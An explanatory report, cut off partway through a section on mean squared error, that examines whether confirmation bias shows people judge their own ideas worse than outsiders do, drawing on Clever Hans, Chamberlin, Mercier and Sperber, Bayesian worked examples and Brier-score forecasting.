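# Confirmation bias and whether people are worse judges of their own ideas than others are

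## What confirmation bias is and what is claimed about people's own ideas

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, interpret or weigh evidence in a way that unduly favours a belief or hypothesis one already holds. Psychologists have run experiments on it since about 1960, but the idea is much older. Nickerson's 1998 review, *Confirmation Bias*, quotes Francis Bacon writing in 1620 that once a mind has adopted an opinion, it pulls everything else into line with it. Many people conclude from the bias that people judge their own ideas badly and should leave the judging to others, which may be right but doesn't follow from the bias alone.

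A well-documented case comes from Berlin in 1904. A former mathematics teacher named von Osten believed that horses could learn to think, and he had spent about four years teaching one named Hans to count, calculate and read. Hans answered by tapping a forefoot. When asked for the sum of 2/5 and 1/2, he tapped nine times and then ten. Von Osten mostly asked questions whose answers he knew, as teachers do, and Hans got nearly all of them right.

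In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Pfungst (1911) reported showing the horse Hans cards with numbers on them, sometimes letting only the horse see the number. Hans was right in 98% of 42 trials when the questioner knew the number and in 8% of 49 trials when the questioner did not. He had been watching for tiny movements that his questioners made without meaning to.

Von Osten explained such failures by saying that the horse could tell when a questioner was ignorant and lost respect for him. When Hans also failed while wearing large blinders, von Osten became furious with the horse, but by the next day he believed in its intelligence as firmly as ever. Soon afterwards he forbade further experiments, complaining that they had been meant to corroborate his theories.

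In this report, the *owner* of an idea, answer or argument is the person who produced it, and an *outsider* is anyone else who judges it. (Some studies write "actor", "author" or "creator" for the owner and "observer" for the outsider.) The case of Hans is only partial evidence that outsiders judge better, because Pfungst was one outsider among thousands and most of the others did no better than von Osten. The zoologist Schillings was sceptical until he himself got correct answers from the horse. Unlike von Osten, he gave up the idea of a thinking horse once he had seen Hans fail hidden-answer tests. One case can't settle whether Schillings or von Osten was more typical.

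### Search, interpretation and revision

Von Osten went wrong in three ways, and they match the three forms of confirmation bias that psychologists usually separate.

One form of confirmation bias is a one-sided search for evidence. A *positive test* examines a case where the hypothesis predicts the effect will occur, and a *negative test* examines a case where it predicts the effect will not. Nickerson borrows an example from the psychologist Friedrich in which an employer suspects that extroverts make the best salespeople. Checking the sales figures of extroverts is a positive test, and checking those of introverts is a negative one. *Selective exposure* is the separate habit of choosing to read or hear information that agrees with what one already thinks. The evidence for it is more mixed than its reputation suggests. Nickerson cites a 1967 review by Sears and Freedman, who found that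 people sometimes chose the agreeable information, sometimes chose the opposing information, and sometimes showed no preference.

In one-sided interpretation, people read the evidence they already have in a biased way. In a 1983 experiment that Nickerson describes, Darley and Gross showed two groups the same videotape of a child taking an academic test. Viewers who believed the child came from a well-off home rated her ability above her grade level, and viewers who believed she came from a poor one rated it below. Psychologists use the term *biased assimilation* when people rate evidence as stronger because it agrees with their prior belief. In *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence*, Stanovich et al. (2013) describe people criticising experimental results more harshly when the results conflict with their opinions, and note that verbal ability did not predict how strongly people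 did this.

People may also fail to revise a belief after seeing evidence against it. In *belief polarisation*, a more dramatic outcome, two people who disagree see the same evidence and then disagree even more.

Nickerson uses "confirmation bias" as a generic name for all of this, and his survey of experiments also covers errors in formal logic, the extra weight people give to whatever they learn first, and overconfidence in their own answers. He sees these as ways people inappropriately bolster a belief whose truth is in question, usually without noticing. He excludes the lawyer who builds a one-sided case on purpose, but includes people who have no personal interest in the hypothesis, because experimenters have found the bias in them too.

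Hahn and Harris (2014), in *What Does It Mean to be Biased*, are less comfortable with such a broad term. They point out that the experiment behind it, Peter Wason's 1960 task in which people had to find the rule behind the numbers 2-4-6, examined search strategy, not motives. The label later spread until it overlapped heavily with *motivated reasoning*, the tendency to reach the conclusions one wants to reach. They add that searching for evidence and evaluating it need quite different standards. Someone could search for evidence lopsidedly and still weigh fairly whatever they found, so a finding about search doesn't establish how good the final judgement is.

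### One's own opinion and a borrowed hypothesis

In many of the classic experiments, the hypothesis was not really the participant's own. Nickerson describes studies by Snyder and colleagues in which some people had to find out whether a stranger was an extrovert and others whether the stranger was an introvert. None of them had any reason to care about the answer, but the first group tended to pick questions to which an extrovert would say yes, and the second group tended to pick questions to which an introvert would.

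*Myside bias* is confirmation bias in favour of one's own opinion, rather than any hypothesis one is testing. Stanovich and Toplak (2023), in *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement*, limit the term to opinions that people hold with conviction. They give the example of a visitor to a planet exactly like Earth except that its roses are always brown. The visitor would readily accept the colour of the roses, but would argue on hearing that the locals consider left-handed people morally inferior.

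They also separate beliefs that observation can verify from beliefs that it can't. One can look up whether health care is the second-largest item in the US federal budget, but facts can only slightly change the opinion that Americans spend too much on health care. They argue that myside bias centres on opinions of this second kind. If so, the bias is awkward evidence that people judge their own ideas badly, because nobody can score the judgements it mostly affects as right or wrong.

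### The claim at issue

The claim is that people judge their own ideas less accurately than outsiders judge those same ideas. To test it, a researcher needs ideas that eventually prove good or bad, and needs both their owners and outsiders to assess them.

The psychologist Thurstone came close to this claim in 1924, in a passage that Nickerson quotes. He wrote that people with nothing at stake in a dispute are "remarkably intelligent about weighing the evidence", but lose this ability when the dispute is their own. Nickerson does not deny that bias grows with personal stake. But he thinks the experiments are hard to reconcile with Thurstone's view of disinterested people, since people treat evidence unevenly even when they have no interest in the answer.

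Three weaker claims often pass for the exact one.

The claim that people favour what they believe just describes confirmation bias. It involves no comparison between how people judge their own ideas and how others judge them. Outsiders have beliefs too, and may be convinced that ideas of this sort never work.

*People overrate their ideas.* This claim does depend on whose idea it is. An *ownership effect* is a change in how someone judges an idea that occurs only because the idea is theirs, so a researcher has to hold the idea constant to detect one. But overrating concerns the general level of a person's ratings, so someone who rates all their ideas too highly may still know which ones are good, and a harsh outsider may not.

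*Criticism from others helps.* Nickerson comes close to this claim when he credits the success of science less to scientists' critical attitude towards their own ideas than to their eagerness to prove other people's false. Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber's theory that people reason mainly to argue with one another is also relevant. But the claim compares people who hear objections to their ideas with people who don't. Someone still has to decide how much each objection matters, and that could well be the person whose idea it is.

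Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, distinguish accuracy goals (wanting to be correct) from directional goals (wanting a particular conclusion) and argue that one person can hold both strongly at once. For example, an inventor about to put her savings into a device badly wants it to work, but she also has more reason than anyone to find out if it won't. Her motives alone therefore don't settle whether she is a worse judge of the device than others are.

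### What a fair judgement would look like

Hutmacher and colleagues also point out that calling a judgement biased requires some idea of what an unbiased one would be. The usual standard is Bayes' rule, which gives the probability a person should assign to a claim after seeing new evidence. The rule combines the probability the person gave the claim beforehand, called the *prior*, with how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true compared with if it were false.

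Psychologists in the 1960s tested people against this rule with bags of coloured chips, in experiments that Hahn and Harris review. Suppose one bag holds 60% blue chips and 40% red, and another holds 40% blue and 60% red. Anna has one of the bags in front of her, and for whatever reason she is 80% sure it is the mostly blue one. She draws a chip and it is red. Imagine 100 such situations. In 80 of them the bag is mostly blue, and a red chip comes out in 32 of those. In the other 20 the bag is mostly red, and a red chip comes out in 12. So red appears 44 times, and in 32 of the 44 the bag is mostly blue:

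(0.4 × 0.8) / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.32 / 0.44 ≈ 0.73

Anna should drop from 80% to about 73%. She has revised too little if she stays at 80% and too much if she falls to 50%. If Ben starts at 20% for the mostly blue bag and sees the same chip, the same calculation takes him to about 14%. He and Anna began 60 points apart and are still 58 points apart, though neither has made a mistake. Persistent disagreement is therefore weak evidence of bias. Estimates that moved in opposite directions would be stronger evidence, at least if the two people agreed about what is in the bags.

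Nickerson stresses the comparison inside the rule, known as the *likelihood ratio*: the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. When the ratio is 1 the evidence is worthless for deciding between them, however well it seems to fit. This is the best description of what von Osten did wrong. A horse that could count would answer correctly when the questioner knew the answer, and so would a horse that watched the questioner. Years of correct answers could not separate the two. The hidden card could. (It was, incidentally, a positive test: a horse that could read numbers should have got it right.)

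### Scoring forecasts by hand

People can calculate the correct probability for bags of chips but not for a new idea, so researchers wait for the outcome and score the judge against it. The standard measure is the *Brier score*, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if true, 0 if not), averaged over all the forecasts. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25.

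Suppose an inventor states the probability that each of her five devices will work.

| Device | Her probability | Outcome | Gap | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| C | 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| D | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| E | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.36 |

The squared gaps add up to 0.75, and dividing by five gives a Brier score of 0.15.

*Calibration* is how closely stated confidence matches the share of judgements that prove right. Hers looks mediocre, though five forecasts are far too few to measure anybody's calibration. The devices she put at 90% all worked, which is close to her forecast, but neither of those she put at 60% did. Her probabilities add up to 3.9 working devices, and 3 worked. Real studies use many more forecasts. In one that Nickerson cites, physicians examined patients at a walk-in clinic, and only about 20% of the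 patients they gave an 80 to 90% chance of pneumonia had it. Weather forecasters do much better, probably because they learn every day whether they were right.

*Resolution* is how well a judge's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The inventor's resolution is excellent because she gave every device that worked a higher confidence rating than every device that failed.

An outsider who knows that about 60% of such devices work might give all five a probability of 0.6. Three of the five worked, so his calibration is perfect, but his resolution is zero because he does not distinguish between the devices. His squared gaps are 0.16 for each of the three that worked and 0.36 for each of the two that failed. They total 1.20, and their average, the Brier score, is 0.24.

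The two qualities combine in a simple formula:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

Calibration error is the average squared distance between each stated probability and the share of devices given that probability that worked. Resolution is the average squared distance between that share and the overall success rate. Uncertainty is the overall success rate times the failure rate, here 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. It depends only on the devices, so it is the same for both judges. The score is calibration error minus resolution plus uncertainty, which is 0.15 − 0.24 + 0.24 = 0.15 for the inventor and 0 − 0 + 0.24 = 0.24 for the outsider.

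So she overrates her own devices but still judges them more accurately than the outsider does. If she had said 0.9 for all five, her score would have been 0.33, and the outsider would have scored much better.

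## The case that others judge an idea better than its owner

An inventor who overrates her devices can still predict their success better than a cautious outsider, so anyone who thinks outsiders usually judge better has to explain why owners would make larger mistakes. One explanation, much older than experimental psychology, is that people grow fond of their ideas and misread the evidence about them. A newer one, from evolutionary theory, is given by Mercier and Sperber (2011) in *Why do humans reason?*, where they argue that reasoning evolved for arguing with other people. If so, people should make one-sided and rather weak cases for their own ideas but be good at assessing other people's cases.

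### Attachment to an idea

Nickerson quotes the *Novum Organum*, Bacon's 1620 book on scientific method. Bacon wrote that once people adopt an opinion, they neglect or despise the examples against it, or draw some distinction to set them aside, even when those examples are more numerous and weightier than the ones for it. He said believers in astrology, dreams and omens remember the predictions that came true and ignore the failures, even when there were many more failures, and he thought philosophers and scientists did the same.

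His complaint covers any opinion a person holds, including one that everybody else holds too. The geologist Chamberlin narrowed it to ideas people come up with themselves in *The Method of Multiple Working Hypotheses* (1890). He wrote that scientists grow fond of an original explanation as soon as they think of one that seems satisfactory. It becomes their "intellectual child", and dearer to them as it grows into a theory. They may sincerely call the theory provisional, but Chamberlin calls their attitude "lovingly tentative". Without noticing, they magnify the facts that fit, neglect those that don't, and look for more that fit. Eventually the evidence seems overwhelming to them and they let the theory determine what they investigate. Chamberlin thought this ruined an investigation unless the theory happened to be true.

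Nickerson adds cases from the history of science. Louis Pasteur was convinced that life does not arise spontaneously, and he refused to publish his own results that seemed to show otherwise because he thought any such experiment must be flawed. Robert Millikan, who won a Nobel prize for measuring the charge of the electron, published only 58 of his 107 observations, leaving out those that did not fit his hypothesis. The historian I. B. Cohen documented many scientists who clung to theories long after the evidence had persuaded colleagues with less at stake.

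Cohen's cases bear most directly on the claim, because they compare owners with outsiders who had the same evidence. But the owners in them all turned out to be wrong. Pasteur was stubborn too in holding that life does not arise spontaneously, and he was right. Nickerson also describes how, in the early 1930s, the astronomer Arthur Eddington rejected Subrahmanyan Chandrasekhar's prediction that sufficiently heavy cold stars would collapse to a point. Chandrasekhar was so discouraged that he dropped the subject for most of his career, but his line of thinking later led to the accepted theory of black holes. Such cases can't establish how often the owner is the one who is mistaken.

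None of these writers sets out the whole inference from attachment to better outside judges. It needs something like the following premises:

1. Producing an idea makes a person attached to it.
2. Attached people seek, interpret and weigh evidence in a way that unduly favours the idea.
3. Treating the evidence this way makes their final judgement of the idea less accurate.
4. Outsiders do not share the attachment, and no bias of their own does as much damage.
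5. Owners do not know anything about the idea that makes up for the damage.

Therefore, outsiders judge an idea more accurately than its owner does.

The evidence for these premises is uneven. Chamberlin bases the claim that authorship itself creates attachment on his impression of how scientists behave. Most of the experiments Nickerson reviews concern lopsided treatment of evidence, and they do not show how much less accurate it makes people. Nickerson's doubts about Thurstone's disinterested people count against the premise about outsiders. The premise about the owner's knowledge, which people rarely state, may be the most doubtful. Someone who has worked on an idea for years has probably seen it fail in ways that an outsider has never heard of.

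Chamberlin concluded that scientists should work with several hypotheses at once, not that they should hand their theories to somebody else to judge. Investigators should think up every reasonable explanation and treat them all as their own, including those first proposed by others, so that no single one could become the favourite. His example was the origin of the Great Lakes. Rivers had cut valleys there before the ice came, glaciers then deepened them, and the earth's crust also bent downwards beneath them. A geologist who considered only the glaciers would find good evidence for that theory and stop, without asking how much the rivers and the crust had contributed.

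### Reasoning as a means of arguing

Mercier and Sperber use "reasoning" in a narrow sense, for finding and assessing reasons to accept a conclusion. Most thinking, such as assuming that your keys are where you left them, does not involve it. Philosophers since Descartes have mostly supposed that reasoning exists to improve the thinker's own beliefs and decisions. This view makes confirmation bias hard to understand, because an ability that evolved for finding the truth should not so regularly lead people to defend what they already think.

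Mercier and Sperber propose that the main function of reasoning is to exchange arguments. By "function" they mean the effect that explains why a trait evolved and persisted. Feet can be used for running, but they are better suited to walking, so walking is their main function. Similarly, people can reason alone, but Mercier and Sperber think reasoning is better suited to argument.

Their explanation starts from the problem that people depend heavily on what others tell them, and others may be mistaken or dishonest. Listeners could protect themselves by believing only those they trust, but they would then reject many things that are true. In *The Argumentative Theory*, Mercier (2016) gives the example of Sarah, who is planning to take subway line A. If Martin just tells her to take line B, she may ignore him. If he adds that line A wasn't working that morning, she will probably change her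 plans, even if she doesn't think much of his judgement in general. Martin gains because Sarah believes him, and she gains a true belief she would otherwise have rejected.

Mercier expects speakers and listeners to reason differently because they want different things from an argument. Speakers want to convince, and reasons against their own view don't help with that, so he expects them to produce arguments for their own side and against the other. He also expects them to be lazy, offering the first decent argument that comes to mind and waiting for the reply. Suppose Sarah wants to rent an apartment in Soho and Martin prefers one in Brooklyn. Martin says that Brooklyn would shorten his commute. Sarah replies that it would lengthen hers, and he answers that she goes to work only twice a week while he goes every weekday. He could have prepared for that objection, but then he would also have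 had to prepare for all the ones she never raised, such as that the new route would take her through unsavoury parts of the city. Mercier and Sperber (2019), in *Replies to Critics*, add that if an easy argument works, the speaker has no reason to look for a better one.

Listeners, by contrast, lose out both when they accept a bad argument and when they reject a good one. Mercier therefore expects them to be demanding but objective, even when an argument contradicts their views or comes from someone they distrust. Mercier and Sperber report what they call preliminary results from an experiment in which people received equally strong arguments from highly trusted and highly distrusted sources. The source did not seem to affect how people evaluated the arguments.

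The theory predicts that people reason worse when nobody challenges them. Suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people immediately think that the ball costs 10 cents. It costs 5 cents, which takes a few seconds to check, but Mercier notes that most people who reason about the problem alone find arguments for their first answer and don't check whether they are sound. The same thing should happen in a group whose members already agree, since they all supply arguments for the shared view and nobody examines them. People should reason best when they disagree and all want the right answer, and experiments on groups solving logic problems mostly fit this.

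Mercier and Sperber argue that people are able to find evidence against a claim. They cite a puzzle in which four cards show 4, E, 7 and K. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and participants have to say which cards to turn over to test the rule that every vowel is paired with an even number. The answer is E and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. Most people choose E and 4, and only about 10% get it right. Dawson and colleagues instead tested rules about stereotypes, of the form "all members of group A are Y". When the stereotype was negative and about the participants' own group, more than half chose correctly, compared with fewer than 20% in every other condition. Participants who wanted the rule to be false were much better at finding the cards that could refute it.

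This is why Mercier and Sperber count the bias as a feature. If three engineers each favour a different design for a bridge, each of them could examine all three designs from every side. But it would take less work for each to build the best case for her own design and let the others attack it, and she probably knows the most about it. This works only if people disagree, want the right answer and change their minds when they hear good arguments. Mercier and Sperber accept that the bias can do great harm when these conditions fail. Godfrey-Smith and Yegnashankaran, in *Reasoning as deliberative in function but dialogic in structure and origin* (2011), sketch a rival view on which people reason mainly to reach new conclusions. They do not claim that it is clearly better, and they accept that some forms of confirmation bias make more sense on Mercier and Sperber's view.

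### Whether listeners are good enough

The theory depends on people being good at assessing arguments, and the psychologist Christopher Wolfe doubts that they are. In a commentary published with Mercier and Sperber's article, he cites experiments by Anne Britt and colleagues in which only about 35% of college students could identify the main claims and reasons in arguments, and 37% failed to reject unsupported arguments. In one of his own studies, people were more likely to agree that Paul should walk to the store after reading an absurd reason for it (that walking is the best exercise there will ever be, and exercise can lead to immortality) than after reading none. If outsiders are this easy to persuade, there seems little reason to prefer their judgement of an idea to its owner's.

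Mercier and Sperber reply that most of the studies their critics cite test what people know *about* arguments. People can argue well without being able to label a premise, just as they can speak a language fluently without knowing what a verb is. This seems a fair answer to studies in which people fail to identify claims and reasons, but a weaker one to studies in which they fail to reject an unsupported argument. In response to evidence that people accept absurd reasons, Mercier and Sperber cite an older experiment by Langer and colleagues, in which poor reasons mostly stopped working when the stakes were higher. They conclude that people evaluate an argument properly when they care about its conclusion and disagree with it.

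That reply makes the theory harder to use as a case for disinterested judges. Thurstone's good judge had nothing at stake, whereas Mercier and Sperber's cares about the answer and starts out opposed. Such people are also known for bias, because they tend to criticise studies more harshly when the results conflict with their opinions. Mercier and Sperber say that these people are not really evaluating the studies but producing arguments for an opinion they already hold. This may well be true, but if any biased evaluation can be reclassified as producing arguments, it is hard to say what evidence would count against the claim that people evaluate fairly.

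### A bad judge or a good advocate

Chamberlin describes a fault that owners would be better off without. If he is right, and if outsiders don't have the same fault, there is a good case for taking the decision away from the owner. Mercier and Sperber instead describe a division of labour in which the owner has the useful job of finding everything that can be said for the idea. A committee that excluded the owner would lose the person most likely to do this well.

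They also tie the bias to whether a person is producing an argument or assessing one, so the owner and the critic can trade places. On this theory, a critic who raises an objection is producing an argument, and would be as one-sided and lazy about it as the owner was. The owner, now the listener, would assess the objection well. The critic therefore has no better claim than the owner to make the final decision, as long as each has listened to the other. The most direct test of whether people are tougher on other people's arguments was an experiment that gave them their own arguments back, disguised as someone else's.

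The theory also concerns arguments rather than ideas. Martin's first argument for the Brooklyn apartment was weak because he left out how often he and Sarah each went to work. Sarah was right to reject the argument, but Brooklyn may still have been the better choice. Someone who is excellent at spotting weak arguments could turn down many good ideas that their owners defend badly.

### Whether clever people can correct themselves

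Clever or open-minded people would have less need of outsiders to judge their ideas if they could correct for their own bias, but the evidence that they can is surprisingly weak. Stanovich and Toplak have spent about 25 years developing a questionnaire on *actively open-minded thinking*, the willingness to consider other opinions and contrary evidence before reaching a conclusion. People rate how much they agree with statements such as "Changing your mind is a sign of weakness". Their scores did correlate with results on all 20 parts of a broad test of rational thinking, and on 17 of them explained differences that intelligence did not.

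Myside bias is the exception. In one study, people gave more arguments for their own position than against it, and those who scored high on open-mindedness did so about as much as everyone else. Another study found no significant link between open-mindedness and the bias, either in producing arguments or in evaluating evidence. In a study of opinions on climate change, liberals and conservatives with high scores were further apart than those with low scores. Other researchers looked for this wider gap and did not find it, but they also found no sign that open-mindedness narrowed the gap. Stanovich and Toplak call the overall result disconcerting, since avoiding myside bias is supposed to be central to open-minded thinking.

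Intelligence seems to help just as little, as Stanovich and others had already found for verbal ability. So being clever and fair-minded in general is not a good reason for owners to trust their own judgement of a cherished idea. Cleverness could even make their judgement worse. Mercier cites studies in which the best reasoners or the most knowledgeable people were the most biased, as one would expect if they use their skill to find better arguments for their own side.

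Stanovich and Toplak report that people who show strong myside bias on one subject do not tend to show it on another, while some beliefs reliably provoke more of it than others. If so, it is probably better to choose an outside judge who has no strong convictions about the particular idea than to look for someone who is unusually impartial in general.

These results concern convictions, however, and many ideas are not convictions. Stanovich and Toplak contrast myside bias with *belief bias*, in which ordinary knowledge gets in the way of logic. For example, people may accept the argument "all living things need water; roses need water; therefore roses are living things" because they know the conclusion is true, although it does not follow. Open-minded people are better at avoiding belief bias, which is also more closely related to intelligence than myside bias is. An inventor's confidence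 in her device resembles both cases, since she can test the device but cares a great deal about the result, so it is unclear whether intelligence would help her judge it.

Chamberlin was recommending a habit of work rather than a kind of person, and there is some evidence that habits can help. Mercier and Sperber describe an experiment by Koriat and colleagues in which people answered general knowledge questions, such as whether the Sabines were part of ancient India or ancient Rome. Those who had to give reasons for their answer were as overconfident as those who gave no reasons, presumably because people think of supporting reasons anyway. Those who had to give reasons against their answer were much less overconfident. But few people care about such questions as much as Chamberlin's scientists cared about their theories, and the participants looked for reasons against their answers only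 because an experimenter told them to.

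## The case that bias findings do not show owners to be worse judges

Outsiders don't necessarily judge ideas more accurately than their owners do, even if owners become attached to their ideas, look for evidence that supports them, and mostly can't correct for these biases. Few studies of bias compare owners with outsiders in a way that could settle the question. Psychologists also disagree about what an unbiased judgement would look like, and owners often know enough about their ideas to make up for some favouritism.

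### What a study would have to do

To test whether owners judge their ideas worse than outsiders do, a researcher has to have both judge the same idea, find out independently who was right, and control or at least record what each knows about the idea. Ideally, the researcher assigns ownership at random. Most classic experiments on confirmation bias lack an owner or an outsider because psychologists designed them to answer other questions.

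Suppose an engineer rates her own proposal 8 out of 10 and a colleague's 6. She may be favouring herself, or her proposal may be better. Averaging over a whole department rules out the second explanation, since the proposals can't all be better than one another, but it only shows that engineers favour their own work. To learn who judges a proposal better, a researcher needs the engineer's rating and her colleague's rating of the same proposal.

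The researcher also needs to know how good the proposal is, and can't use the colleagues' average rating to measure this, because that would make the outsiders right by definition. The rating is a tempting substitute because the truth about an idea may take years to emerge. Hahn and Harris describe a similar problem in early research on how well people judge one another's characters. Researchers had group members rate each other and treated agreement as accuracy. Critiques by the psychologists Cronbach and Gage in the mid-1950s largely ended this line of work.

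Differences in knowledge are harder to deal with, because a well-informed person and a biased one can react to evidence in the same way. Suppose a device is either good, passing 90% of its tests, or poor, passing 30%. Its inventor and an outsider both start out 50% sure that it is good. The inventor then sees it pass three tests that the outsider never hears about, which raises her confidence to about 96%. If both then see it fail a test, Bayes' rule implies that her confidence should fall to about 79% and the outsider's to 12.5%. She would look as stubborn as von Osten to anyone who didn't know about the three earlier tests.

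This difficulty affects much of the research on political bias. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, criticise two standard designs. In one, participants read about identical methods that lead either to a result they like or to one they don't. In the other, they read identical information with an endorsement from their own side or the opposing one. Researchers usually attribute any difference in reasoning to participants' motives, but Tappin and colleagues argue that both designs change other things too. For instance, someone with good reason to expect a different result has some reason to suspect the methods. This weakens the evidence that people criticise experiments more harshly when they dislike the results.

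Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, avoided the problem by changing the order of the information. Someone who is simply learning should reach the same opinion in any order, while someone whose loyalties colour what they read should be more affected if they learn their party's position first. The participants judged real American ballot propositions, and at first they looked biased. They found reasons more persuasive when these matched their existing views, and an endorsement from their own party moved their voting intentions more than twice as much as a reason in favour did. But hearing the endorsement first made no difference. People who honestly believe that their party tends to back good policies would behave the same way.

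Assigning ownership at random matters because owners are not a random selection of people. If company founders overrate their companies, founding a company may have made them optimistic, or optimists may be more likely to found companies. Random assignment would separate these explanations, but someone who received an idea ten minutes ago lacks the inventor's knowledge of it and affection for it. A laboratory experiment can therefore isolate the effect of ownership, but researchers need to study real owners with real ideas to find out who judges better.

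### Whether the usual standard is right

Hahn and Harris think that psychologists have often been wrong about what an unbiased person would do. They set three requirements for showing that a bias harms accuracy: people must be wrong on average, they must be wrong across a wide range of situations, and some other procedure that they could actually follow must do better. Hahn and Harris argue that most research on bias fails to meet at least one of these requirements. For example, people tend to think they are better than their peers at easy tasks but worse at difficult ones. They also accept Klayman and Ha's argument that positive tests are often the more effective ones, which limits how much accuracy people lose by preferring them.

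The wrong standard can make sensible people look biased. Psychologists have inferred that people are unrealistically optimistic because, on average, they put their own risk of an illness below the average person's risk. Suppose that 5% of people will get a disease, but everybody thinks the figure is 10%, since people tend to overestimate small probabilities. Half of those who will get it have a family history of it, and so do a tenth of those who won't. If everyone applies Bayes' rule to the 10% figure, people with a family history will put their risk at about 36% and everybody else at about 6%. Only 12% of people have a family history, so the average estimate is about 9.4%. That is below the 10% they believe is the average risk, so the group looks optimistic even though nobody has done any wishful thinking.

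The standard for judging responses to mixed evidence is also disputed. In a 1979 experiment, Lord, Ross and Lepper gave supporters and opponents of capital punishment one study suggesting that it deters crime and another suggesting that it doesn't. Both sides found the study that supported their view more convincing and became more confident in that view. This seems to violate what the psychologist Baron calls the neutral evidence principle, under which evidence that fits a belief and its opposite equally well should not strengthen the belief.

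Hahn and Harris reply that the participants saw only reports of evidence, and that the value of a report depends on how trustworthy its source is. People rightly judge sources partly by what they report. If a newspaper announces that a new drug cures every cancer, a sensible reader becomes slightly more confident in the drug and trusts the newspaper much less. So two people who already disagree may reasonably trust different studies. The philosopher Olsson simulated a population that updated its beliefs and its trust in this way. Some members ended up believing something false and distrusting everyone who disagreed with them, but most settled on the truth.

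How much this excuses an owner depends on where her confidence came from. An inventor who has seen three hundred successful tests has good reason to suspect a critic who reports a failure. An inventor who is merely fond of the device would distrust the critic just as much without having that reason. Hahn and Harris do not claim that people weigh evidence correctly. In the experiments with bags of coloured chips, people usually changed their minds less than Bayes' rule requires, and they did not always return to where they had started after evidence that should have cancelled out. But hardly anyone can have cared which bag they had, so Hahn and Harris count these results against the idea that such errors come from wanting a particular answer.

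They conclude that, after a century of research, it is "far from clear" how much systematic bias people show that actually makes their judgments less accurate. That leaves the claim that owners are worse judges of their own ideas neither proved nor refuted.

### Whether some confirmation bias is useful

Some researchers argue that confirmation bias benefits people. Mercier and Sperber's theory of reasoning is the best-known example, but even some who agree that the bias is beneficial criticize the theory. Michel and Peters (2020), in *Confirmation bias without rhyme or reason*, argue that people also show the bias outside reasoning, where a theory about the purpose of reasoning can't explain it. Peters (2020), in *What Is the Function of Confirmation Bias?* (a different Peters), collects other objections. One is that speakers can answer an objection better if they anticipated it. Another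 is that people who offer lazy arguments risk looking foolish to those whose cooperation they need. Peters also doubts that the bias evolved because it helps groups explore rival ideas thoroughly, since this requires members to start with different opinions, and hunter-gatherer bands probably thought much alike.

Peters proposes instead that the bias helps people make their beliefs come true. Suppose a teacher wrongly thinks a pupil is above average. She gives him harder work and encourages him, and he eventually becomes above average. If she had noticed every sign of his mediocrity, she might have given up. Peters cites studies in which such expectations came true only when the person holding them was certain. They also tend to come true only when they are believable, the target can change, and the person holding them has more power than the target.

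The evidence that the bias evolved for this purpose is thin. If it did, it should be stronger for beliefs about people than for other beliefs, but Peters acknowledges that nobody has compared the two systematically. He relies partly on an experiment in which researchers gave behavioural ecologists opposite expectations about how male and female salamanders would behave, then had them watch the animals. The expectations biased their observations only slightly or moderately, whereas other experiments have found larger effects when people judge people.

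For owners, the account matters most when an idea needs other people's help. A founder's conviction may attract the staff and investors her company needs, whereas a designer's belief in a bridge doesn't make it stronger. An outsider who ignored the effect of the founder's conviction would forecast too low a chance of success, but that wouldn't make the founder a better judge of how good her idea was to begin with.

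In *The adaptive nature of confirmation bias*, Brody, Friston and colleagues (2026) make the bolder argument that a biased search for evidence can be the most accurate kind. They imagine a reader choosing a newspaper to find out whether energy prices will rise. The newspapers differ in slant, and each gives an unreliable yes or no. Brody and colleagues calculate that, to minimize the chance of ending up with the wrong answer, an undecided reader should choose a neutral newspaper, and a reader who leans one way should choose a newspaper that leans the same way. The more confident the reader, the more slanted the newspaper should be.

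Suppose the reader starts by giving one of the two answers a probability of *p*, and then consults *n* newspapers, choosing the best one each time in light of the previous result. The chance of ending up with the wrong answer is

½ × (1 − √(1 − 4*p*(1 − *p*)*c*ⁿ))

where *c* is a number between 0 and 1 that is higher when the two possibilities are harder to tell apart. With the value that Brody and colleagues use in their illustrations, about 0.85, a reader who starts undecided is wrong 31% of the time after one newspaper, 5% after ten and 1% after twenty. The reader also needs to remember only the latest result, because the choice of newspaper already reflects all the earlier ones.

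The proof needs some unusual conditions. The newspapers must be incompatible, meaning that ordinary probability theory can't describe their answers together and that the order in which they are read changes the reader's opinion. Brody and colleagues model this with the mathematics of quantum theory, without supposing that anything physically quantum happens in the reader's head. The reader must also be able to choose any degree of slant. In the case they consider with only two newspapers, the one that minimises mistakes is not the one that provides the most information. Finally, every newspaper must be honest, and Brody and colleagues warn that confirmation bias can be harmful when a source is deliberately misleading.

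They ran no experiments, so we don't know whether people lean by anything like the right amount. They compare against a reader who has to keep consulting a single source, so some of the advantage comes from having a choice at all. The result also doesn't justify any extra slant by owners. The best slant depends on how probable a hypothesis is, and an owner who leans further towards it because it is hers will make more mistakes.

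Pilgrim, Sanborn and colleagues (2024) offer a more modest defence of people's judgement in *Confirmation bias emerges from an approximation to Bayesian reasoning*. People who hear a claim have to judge both the claim and its source. In the model, they save effort by treating these two judgements as independent, which produces confirmation bias. On this view the bias is a side effect of a reasonable shortcut, and outsiders who take the same shortcut should have it too.

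### When the owner knows more

The inventor who overrated her five devices still judged them more accurately than the cautious outsider did. Statisticians can explain such cases with *mean squared error*, which averages squared errors as the Brier score does, but for estimates of any quantity. It has two parts:

mean squared error = bias² + variance

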